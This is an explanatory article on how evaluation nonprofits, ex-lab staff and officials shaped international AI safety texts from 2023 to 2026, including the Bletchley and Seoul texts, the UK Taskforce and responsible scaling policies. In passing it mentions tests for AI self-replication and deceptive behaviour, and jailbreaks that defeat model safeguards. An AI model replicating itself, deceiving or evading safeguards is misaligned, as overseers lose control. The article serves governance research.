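# AI safety nonprofits and lab-adjacent experts as co-authors of international AI safety texts

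## Who drafts international AI safety texts, and the dispute over their independence

International AI safety texts are declarations, commitments, codes of practice and expert reports on the risks of artificial intelligence, intended for more than one country. Most have no legal force. Governments, the European Union and the United Nations have issued or sponsored several since November 2023, and people other than diplomats and civil servants helped shape them.

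Some drafters came from evaluation nonprofits, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Others came from AI governance institutes, or had once worked for a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them can be called lab-adjacent experts, meaning people outside the frontier developers who once worked for one, test its models, advise it or share its funders.

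That closeness to the industry has led to a dispute over how the experts influenced the texts. One view is that independent experts pushed the texts away from what companies wanted. The other is that experts tied to the companies by career, funding or outlook brought company-friendly assumptions into the texts, adding to whatever the companies' own lobbyists achieved.

### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

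- November 2023, the Bletchley Declaration. At a summit in England, 28 countries, China and the United States among them, and the European Union agreed a statement on the risks of the most capable models, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- May 2024, the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies undertook to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk; AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the wording.
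- September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*. An advisory body of 39 people from 33 countries, whom the UN Secretary-General had convened the previous October, made recommendations on international governance, as the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page relates.
- January 2025 and February 2026, the International AI Safety Report. A team of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks.
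- July 2025, the EU code. Independent experts prepared a voluntary tool with which model providers can show that they comply with parts of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).
- August 2025 to July 2026, the UN scientific panel. The General Assembly created a 40-member body to assess the evidence on AI every year, and the panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) recorded.

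The companies' commitments from the Seoul summit are easy to confuse with the Seoul Declaration, a separate document agreed by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration's text. When people argue about who influenced "Seoul", they usually mean the companies' text, because it contains the thresholds.

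### Why governments asked outsiders

The political scientist Peter Haas described the underlying problem in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks. He wrote that states facing a technical question with uncertain consequences need more than raw data or guesses about other states' intentions. They also need someone to explain how a process works and what is likely to follow from a given action. His examples included the ozone layer and nuclear strategy.

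The problem was severe with frontier AI, because officials lacked the expertise and companies held the information. The UK's technology department had a single frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and the government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to recruit more. The Taskforce (2023) argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests of dangerous capabilities, since otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". In 2026, a UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, still lacked the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to a Reuters account in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

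Outsiders need a developer's permission to study a model before its release, so the Taskforce relied on the companies' promises of deep access. One of its first partners was ARC Evals, the evaluation nonprofit now called METR, which had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release. That access was part of the reason ARC Evals knew things that civil servants did not. Defenders of the arrangement can fairly say that the alternative in 2023 was to take the developers' word. But the companies had often made possible the experience that qualified people to check them, which supports arguments on both sides of the dispute.

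### Four drafting roles

A person can influence a text as an official, a chair, an adviser or a commenter, and control over the wording falls steeply from the first role to the last. But titles are a poor guide to that control, so it helps to look at who writes the sentences and who can delete them.

Officials, who work for governments or international bodies, draft and negotiate the wording of declarations. An expert who joins a ministry can therefore be present when a sentence is first drafted, but the expert's ministers and then the other delegations must still approve it. The Bletchley Declaration shows signs of such bargaining. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but also recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Officials are also subject to civil-service rules. The Taskforce told its recruits that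 they would be covered by the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government.

A chair runs a drafting process and often writes the new drafts between rounds of comment. This can be the strongest position open to an outsider, because the chair then chooses which objections to meet and how. The EU code consists of three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then judged whether the code was adequate, so the independent experts controlled its wording but not its legal standing.

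The chairs of the UN panel have less control. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, whom the 40 members elected in March 2026, as facilitators. No UN office reviews or approves the findings, which gives the members as a group unusual freedom but does not determine how they share it. When the General Assembly appointed them, the British delegate urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

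Bengio sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 with Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI before co-founding the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which ARC Evals came. Members of such boards have access and can give their opinions, but they have no vote on a text and the drafters may ignore them. Members of the UN's 2023–24 advisory body, by contrast, wrote their whole report themselves, in their personal capacity. No state had to accept it, but a General Assembly resolution in August 2025 established both the scientific panel and the global dialogue they had proposed.

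The best evidence on what written comments achieve comes from American federal rulemaking, where agencies must by law consider the comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other work reviewed in the paper finds that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In the paper's own corpus of 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups when comment length was held constant. That result doesn't show what regulators did with the comments. No one is obliged to consider comments on a summit declaration, so the American findings probably overstate commenters'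 power over international texts.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, loosely, is rule-making that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on technology regulation, uses a broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which includes any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that standard, almost every AI text is captured, since companies commented on most of them.

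Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter test, under which industry influence on policymakers must have produced a policy outcome that harms the public interest. A good rule that companies lobbied for would not meet it. This narrower definition is more useful for judging drafters because critics must say which clause is harmful and how it got there.

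Companies can put pressure on regulators through lobbying, donations and the prospect of a well-paid job after public service. They can also make regulators dependent on them for information, by deciding what regulators see or by burying them in technical material. Regulators may also come to share the industry's outlook through common backgrounds, friendships and deference to high-status people. Wei and colleagues call this cultural capture, and it can happen without anyone intending it. All of these forms of influence can also work indirectly, when a company influences a think tank, university group or private standards body that then influences the government. The second-channel view is essentially a claim about this indirect route. Wei and colleagues add the condition that the intermediary must move policy towards a harmful outcome, so a company grant to a research group is not enough.

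They put these ideas to AI policy experts in 17 interviews in early 2024. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academics in 10. Most interviewees nonetheless did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and their worries were mainly about rules that were too weak or absent. The sample was small, they invited nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models, and the findings cover only expert opinion on US policy at that time.

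Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are far less cautious. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they call the joint influence of companies and governments an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, of which they found 249 instances in 100 news articles, and they distinguish regulatory capture from epistemic capture, meaning industry influence over research and the media. They also assert that successive drafts of the EU code grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. Their count shows which mechanisms journalists write about and, by their own account, does not measure how much capture occurs.

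### Epistemic communities

Haas offered a more benign account of the same closeness between experts and officials. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in some field. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Such a community need not include natural scientists, but Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked only at scientists.

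When officials are uncertain, they ask experts for help. The experts interpret the problem and so shape what a government takes its own interests to be. If these experts go on to win posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence becomes institutional and can outlast the original emergency. Haas held that the distribution of power between and within states limits what experts can achieve, and a case study in the same journal issue suggested that expert agreement counted only in areas away from day-to-day politics.

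By this definition, an epistemic community could serve the public or an industry. Scholars have begun to study the AI safety field as a community with its own standards of evidence, and observers may disagree about whether its members' ease with officials reflects a shared diagnosis of a real danger or cultural capture. Showing that experts and officials think alike can't settle that disagreement. It depends on where their shared beliefs came from and whether the clauses based on those beliefs hurt anyone.

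### What each view predicts

If the experts were a counterweight to companies, the final texts should contain clauses that companies opposed, preferably with a record of who proposed and opposed them. If the experts were a second channel for company influence, the texts should have clauses that companies welcomed and omissions that suit them, and the drafters responsible should have ties to those companies.

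A strict text is weak evidence that its drafters were independent of industry. In the classic economic theory of capture, established firms seek demanding rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, so a costly testing requirement could hurt or help a frontier developer. A company's signature is also ambiguous, since firms sign both what they like and what they expect to be unable to avoid. The Commission's list of signatories to the EU code includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which deals with systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. This may hint that the safety chapter was less demanding for xAI than the others, but xAI is one company, and its reasons may have had nothing to do with who drafted each chapter.

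The accusers' motives also make claims of capture harder to assess. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these claims are sincere, particularly when they come from corporate actors who stand to gain from them. The accusation can come from a rights group that thinks the safety experts are too close to the companies or from an investor who wants no regulation.

Both views can be right about different clauses of the same text. In the Seoul commitments, the companies promise, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. One would expect a counterweight to seek a serious promise like this. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", and they consider the results of outside testing only "as appropriate". A second channel would have reason to leave those phrases alone. Readers cannot tell from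 the finished text whether anyone from a nonprofit proposed the promise, or whether a company insisted on the qualifications.

Personal ties are usually easier to document than drafting history, which may be why public controversy tends to start there. UN panel members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Before the panel had met, Ukraine abstained in the vote on its membership, citing a Russian nominee's reported role at a state-owned bank. Possible sources of bias therefore extend beyond AI companies. More relevant to the present dispute, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published by the news outlet Byline Times in September 2026, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts"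 of interest. If the allegation is correct, it fulfils the second-channel view's prediction about drafters' ties, but ties alone would not establish that they influenced the wording of any passage in the July report.

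## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit texts

Britain announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023 and held it on 1 and 2 November. Between those dates, the government built up the Frontier AI Taskforce, recruiting from AI companies and from the nonprofits that tested or studied those companies' models. TIME credits the entrepreneur Matt Clifford with helping to design the unit in spring 2023, modelled on the country's Vaccine Taskforce. The unit's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, answered to both the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary.

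The evidence that the Taskforce influenced the Bletchley texts is much stronger for some documents than for others. The Taskforce and the summit shared people, partners and a deadline, but this overlap is not enough to conclude that the Taskforce wrote everything the summit produced.

### The board, the staff and the partners

The Taskforce's advisory board began with seven members, three of whom held national security posts. Anne Keast-Butler ran GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, a former venture capitalist, was chief scientific adviser for national security. Bengio and Christiano supplied the AI research expertise, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner, knew how doctors were using the technology.

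Clifford was vice-chair, the prime minister's joint representative for the summit, and chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds speculative research. The Frontier AI Taskforce presented his appointment as a sign of good coordination in the government's AI work. He was the only member it described as having a job at the summit, so the case for direct influence on the declaration is stronger for him than for Bengio or Christiano, who could only advise.

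Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning academic, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme before the summit. Their colleagues included people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three American AI safety research groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Two recruits announced at the end of October had very different backgrounds. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. She had focused on frontier regulation, international governance and safety protocols, which were close to the summit's agenda. Rumman Chowdhury came from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and had previously run an ethics and accountability team at Twitter. She joined to work on the social harms of AI,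 which critics accused the Taskforce of neglecting.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The count began with the three years of Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only specialist, who had paused his doctorate to join. After 11 weeks the total had passed 50 years, and by 30 October it had reached 150. This measure is crude, since a few veterans can count for as much as many newcomers, and it favours people who have worked in or near the companies. Hogarth complained that researchers in industry had long had far more computing power than those in universities or government, which made frontier experience hard to get elsewhere.

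The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its second progress report that it could not match industry salaries and was competing for staff on its mission instead. People who accept lower pay to check AI companies are unlikely to be working for the companies' benefit. But recruiting this way also selects for people who already believe that frontier models may be extremely dangerous, and such a team is likely to agree about which risks deserve attention, whether or not that belief is correct.

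The Taskforce's outside partners came from the same network. ARC Evals agreed to help assess risks just beyond the current frontier before the summit, and the Taskforce brought in Redwood Research and the policy institute RAND to support the work. The cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits chose Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of the coding model Codex while at OpenAI, to lead its side of the collaboration. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops new ways of governing technology, seconded its two founders to design tests of social effects. The Center for AI Safety's task was to connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community before the summit.

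By the end of October there were 11 partners. Apollo Research, one of the later ones, evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and was advising on the possible loss of human control. The partners included commercial firms, such as Faculty and Advai, as well as nonprofits.

### Negotiating the declaration

For the summit's opening day, the Taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth hoped they would persuade governments that they needed to coordinate. But the countries agreed the declaration the same day, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), so the demonstrations can hardly have affected its wording.

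Any influence on the text must have come earlier. Before the summit, the Taskforce and the summit team had together dealt with ministers or senior officials from more than 30 countries. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on 19 October, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The declaration contains the word "catastrophic", so this is a documented case of the prime minister seeking particular language and largely getting it.

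It is harder to say who had convinced Sunak. Bengio and Christiano were advising his Taskforce, and his intelligence agencies were contributing to the government's published analysis of AI risk. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). This weakens the version of the second-channel argument in which companies needed nonprofits to bring worries about catastrophe to Downing Street, since the head of a frontier developer could do so in person.

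Jonathan Black and Clifford represented the prime minister at the summit. Black was a long-serving official who had been a deputy national security adviser and a Brexit negotiator, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*. Clifford was an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms, and TIME reports that he led the summit's negotiations. This makes him the outsider with the best-documented role in making the declaration, though leading the negotiations does not mean he chose the wording, and other governments had to accept the result.

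Clifford, who worked on the summit for ten weeks, told ChinaTalk in the interview *Matt Clifford* that he and his colleagues had expected any agreement that included China to be "thin", with more substantial cooperation among Western countries. A text kept thin so that China could accept it had little room for detailed proposals from companies or nonprofits. Clifford thought it was still worth having, because China felt behind in AI at the time and might not have agreed even to that much a few months later.

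He also noticed that the risks people in Beijing wanted to discuss closely resembled the list one might find on an effective altruism forum, which bears on Haas's idea of an epistemic community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider catastrophic AI risk a top priority. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave a presentation that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the ability of AI systems to replicate themselves. ARC Evals had looked for almost exactly this self-replication ability in its pre-release tests.

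Clifford said he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal. If the vocabulary did spread from the safety community, its members influenced the negotiation without taking part in it, because the parties already shared a way of describing the problem. Drafting records rarely capture that kind of influence. It would not be evidence of company influence unless the companies had introduced the concepts or gained from them.

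The declaration's clause on testing fits both readings. In the text published by the UK government, the signatories gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through safety testing and evaluations. Evaluation nonprofits would have liked to see evaluations mentioned in a document that both China and the United States had accepted. But the clause leaves the duty with developers and does not require independent testing. The Taskforce had taken a much stricter position two months earlier, when it argued for neutral testers.

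That argument had more success in a separate agreement. At the summit, 11 countries and the leading frontier developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. According to TIME, nine companies agreed to give government institutes access to their models before release. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, observed that the agreement had few details. The companies had already promised the Taskforce early access in June, so for Britain the agreement mostly extended an existing arrangement.

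The UK government alone was responsible for two other documents that people often quote as the outcome of Bletchley. As host, it issued the chair's summary. It also published notes on the first day's discussions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), after going over the main points with the chair of each roundtable. The discussions included companies, academics and civil society as well as governments, but statements in the notes do not bind any participant or even represent British policy.

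### The discussion paper and its annex

On 26 October, a week before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a paper meant to inform the discussions. It announced the paper in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. In the acknowledgements, the government thanked eight reviewers by name: Bengio, Christiano, Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. It added that they "only provided comments for consideration". It credited no individual writers and stated that the paper represented neither its own policy nor the reviewers' views.

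Two members of the Taskforce's advisory board commented on the main background paper, which is not enough to call them co-authors. The reviewers held a range of views. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is known for criticising inflated claims about AI. Isaac worked at Google DeepMind, Hooker at the model developer Cohere and Solaiman at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although the acknowledgements do not list employers. Company staff therefore had an open role in the review, and Christiano may also have brought views from his time at OpenAI.

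The paper contains much that a frontier developer would not have wanted. The government argued that companies may underinvest in safety because society bears much of the harm, and that competition could make it hard for a company to keep to strict standards alone. It warned that a few firms might dominate the market and reduce consumer choice. It also discussed bias, disruption to jobs and the degradation of public information, which partly answers the complaint that the summit's organisers cared only about distant catastrophes.

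Other passages would have suited the industry better. The government described the overarching risk as a loss of trust in the technology that would deny people its benefits. It also limited the summit to highly capable general-purpose models, which left out even powerful narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. That scope can be read as a way to give a two-day meeting a manageable subject, or as a decision that directed attention away from the systems already affecting people. It also helped decide whose expertise mattered, because researchers who test frontier models were obviously relevant to the summit.

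The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced a longer annex. Its officials had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, so the work had begun before Hogarth arrived at the Taskforce. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* acknowledges 50 people, including seven who worked for Google DeepMind, among them Hassabis and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The list also includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Stability AI, Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, two Cambridge centres that study extreme risks, and many universities.

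Some of the people listed gave advice, some attended workshops and some commented on drafts, but the list does not show who did what. They did not necessarily share the views in the annex. Still, the document names far more people from companies than from evaluation nonprofits. Given DeepMind's prominence in particular, this open participation is the first place to look for company influence on the summit papers.

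Officials consulted industry when writing the annex, but the annex warned that many of the experts predicting the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence had a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investment was highly likely to influence what industry figures said in public and private. It also noted that independent researchers generally could not see inside the most advanced systems.

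The annex makes only cautious claims about extinction. The officials concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, but that many experts thought it very unlikely. They added that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear present ones would be inefficient. This caution is better explained by a large and divided group of contributors than by the catastrophic-risk community having captured the government's thinking, which would probably have led to a firmer statement.

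### The press investigations of autumn 2023

Journalists were more interested in the people involved than in the texts. The Citizens, a nonprofit journalism organisation, investigated the Taskforce's members in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The article alleged that private interests might have undue influence over the Taskforce and lead it to sideline public safety. It referred readers to a Politico story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda, which raised further concerns about Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

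The strongest allegation concerned Clifford, who was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, an investment firm he had co-founded that helps people start technology companies. In 2022 the firm raised £130 million from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, both of whom had also invested in 2017. Hassabis, who headed a company under discussion at the summit, therefore had a stake in the firm of the man leading the negotiations. Clifford later returned to the firm.

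Bengio was connected to industry through Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded, which had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. Byline Times also described Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and Krueger as part of an effective altruist network, and traced grants and personal links between them and the funder Open Philanthropy. It asked the department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and how the department's conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice, and made a general request for comment. The department did not respond.

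These ties are documented, apart from the unanswered question about Christiano's finances, and the department's silence reflects badly on it. But the investigation does not identify a sentence in any summit text that one of these people inserted, removed or weakened for a company's benefit. The article also implies that Krueger had a larger role than he did by calling him one of only two listed expert researchers. The Taskforce had engaged him to help plan its research before the summit. The claim that companies captured the declaration requires proof of an altered sentence, but the claim of a conflict of interest does not, because conflict rules are meant to prevent such doubts from arising.

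Byline Times argued that large technology companies gain when talk of doom distracts from their present conduct and raises barriers to new competitors. That motive is plausible for some companies, but it fits less well with a discussion paper that warned about market concentration, or with the hiring of Chowdhury and the Collective Intelligence Project to examine social effects. Still, frontier risk remained the organising idea, and rights groups protested separately that the guest list left out the people AI was already harming.

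The Taskforce had already argued publicly, before the article appeared, that companies should not mark their own homework. The critics did not explain how Britain could have built its own expertise in a few months without hiring people who knew the systems. But the Taskforce's argument does not show that the people it hired were neutral. A tester who has left OpenAI may be willing to embarrass the company and may still share its view of which dangers are worth testing for, and nothing in the Taskforce's structure addressed that shared view.

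In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a milder form of the complaint. It described the risk of regulatory capture as "real and growing" and found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Computer Weekly reported that the committee also questioned how openly the government appointed its expert advisers, and warned that a perception of conflicts of interest was undermining confidence. The committee wanted more attention to near-term security and social risks, but also to commercial opportunity, because it feared that Britain would come to depend on foreign technology firms.

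In its May 2024 reply, the government told the committee that everyone joining the research unit had to declare conflicts of interest. This was at least part of the answer that the department had withheld from Byline Times. The reply did not make clear what happened after someone declared a conflict.

### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

A week before the summit, Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) would continue the Taskforce's work. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, and people with recent careers at frontier developers had moved from advising and supporting the unit to running parts of it. Leung, who had joined from OpenAI seven months earlier, was its chief technology officer. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, Gal remained a research director, alongside Geoffrey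 Irving, who had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield.

Some of their work was unwelcome to their former employers. In April 2024 the institute tested publicly available models and reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, could defeat the safeguards. It had also tested one frontier model before release. These results are the best support here for the counterweight view, since a government body had reported a weakness in the companies' products. But the institute had no power to require access to models, and its chair said at the time that Britain had not introduced new AI legislation and that premature rules could damage innovation. A critic could reasonably argue that voluntary testing suited the companies much better than a statute would have.

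The institute also provided the secretariat for the next major text, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned Bengio to chair the report and planned an advisory panel of representatives from the countries that had attended. Bengio had advised the Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, but only months earlier his role in the summit papers had been limited to comments.

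People who left the summit team took different paths. According to TIME, Clifford was back in government work in 2024, leading the new Labour administration's plan to use AI to promote economic growth. Black, who had spent two decades as an official, now advises businesses, investors and foundations on geopolitics and AI, according to the Ditchley Foundation. His career shows that permanent officials may have private work in prospect just as nonprofit recruits do, though nothing suggests that this affected his conduct at Bletchley.

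In November 2024 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced Hassabis to Keir Starmer's cabinet at the meeting where ministers agreed their commitment to AI, the New Statesman reports. The government had changed since Bletchley and the institute had done a year of testing, but the head of a frontier developer could still make his case to ministers directly.

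## How evaluators' proposals reached the Seoul commitments

The Bletchley Declaration left developers responsible for testing their models but did not settle what they should do if a test went badly. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to stop if safeguards could not keep a model's risks below thresholds set in advance. An evaluation nonprofit had proposed much the same thing eight months earlier, and documents published in between show most of how the idea reached Seoul.

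### ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's first policy

On 26 September 2023 ARC Evals, now METR, published its proposal as a web page titled *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states how dangerous a model it can handle with its current safeguards, and at what point it would have to stop deploying models or making them more capable.

ARC Evals wanted each policy to have five parts. The developer would name the test results that would indicate further scaling was unsafe, describe its current protections, and test often enough to get early warning. It would also commit to a response, including a pause if its protections could not catch up, and let outsiders check whether it was keeping its commitments.

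ARC Evals gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. In that case, the developer should not deploy the model, even internally, without reliable controls on what users could get out of it. It should also not develop further models with such abilities without enough security to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

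ARC Evals thought the policies could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since scaling would stop only if tests found something dangerous. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and hoped regulators would build on them. Companies would gain experience with the tests, giving governments existing practices to start from and "people to hire". So ARC Evals openly planned for methods and staff to pass from companies to regulators, which is close to what the second-channel view alleges. It also thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than the companies set for themselves.

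The proposal had an exception for competition. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

The best-documented transfer of an idea in this sequence is from ARC Evals to Anthropic, although Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published its page. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic recognised ARC Evals' "leadership in originating and spearheading" that framework. The attribution does not rest only on Anthropic, which might have liked being associated with a respected nonprofit, because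 ARC Evals also credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

Anthropic turned the proposal into an operating procedure. It defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and put its Claude 2 model at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic consulted Christiano and ARC Evals when developing those tasks.

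Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it, including gains from better training methods, rose fourfold. It would test again every three months after that to catch later improvements. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin of about sixfold. If a model triggered a test and security for the next level was not ready, Anthropic would pause training while it investigated.

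Anthropic's policy also narrowed ARC Evals' proposal to cover only catastrophes, meaning damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. An Anthropic employee would report to both every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy. The exception for rivals was stricter than ARC Evals', since Anthropic reserved any "substantial loosening" for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

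### The British government's version

In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide that readers could compare the companies' policies against.

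The guide covered nine processes, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Six of the others matched promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023, but capability scaling did not, so the government could not have taken the idea from those promises. By October, however, the government could say that several companies were already putting it into practice.

Officials made several parts of the proposal more demanding. They included thresholds for risk as well as for dangerous capabilities, and gave fraud and cyberattacks as examples, so a company following the guide would have to consider harms much less severe than the catastrophes Anthropic had focused on. They wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They also wanted developers to notify the authorities when a model reached a threshold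 and again before deployment, and to have outside verification, such as independent audits. The section on capability scaling had no exception for developers racing careless rivals.

The guide's wording on pauses was softer, recommending that companies prepare to pause, for example by warning customers that they could lose access and by making contingency plans. It also recommended that they commit to going ahead only with the right safeguards in place. But the government called the guide a "potential menu", not policy, and said developers were best placed to decide which processes applied to them.

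The government thanked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute, RAND, several academic groups and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. ARC Evals was then still part of ARC and planned to become independent in the coming months. The government said the contributors had commented on drafts, discussed research questions and suggested practices, but did not say who contributed what. It also showed the guide to the companies before publication. ARC is therefore documented as a contributor to the guide, but not as having written the threshold section.

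ARC Evals wrote on its September page that it had been consulting several parties about responsible scaling, and a footnote cited a speech by Donelan, a Californian state senator's press release and an Anthropic blog post. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the evaluators were in direct contact with British officials. But Anthropic also acknowledged in its policy the emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. Within a few weeks, the evaluators, the company and the ministry were all using one another's ideas.

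Donelan (2023) put capability scaling on the agenda for developers at Bletchley in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his company's policy there, in a speech that his colleague Hatfield-Dodds (2023) published as *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the government, Anthropic welcomed British support for the approach and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

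### What changed at Seoul

The clauses on stopping show how the proposal evolved:

- METR, then ARC Evals, asked whether a developer was "prepared to pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved".
- Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind.
- The UK government suggested "making preparations to pause development and/or deployment".
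- In the Seoul text reproduced by AGORA, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce its risks enough.

The Seoul commitments were firmer on this point than the British guide. The companies also had to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France. The signatories included firms that had taken no part in the earlier exchanges, such as Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

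Other parts became weaker. The British advice to notify the authorities at each threshold became a general undertaking to share information with trusted actors "as appropriate". The test that different observers should agree on whether a model had breached a threshold became a statement that this "should be possible to assess", without specifying by whom. Instead of arranging outside verification, companies had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing their models and their compliance.

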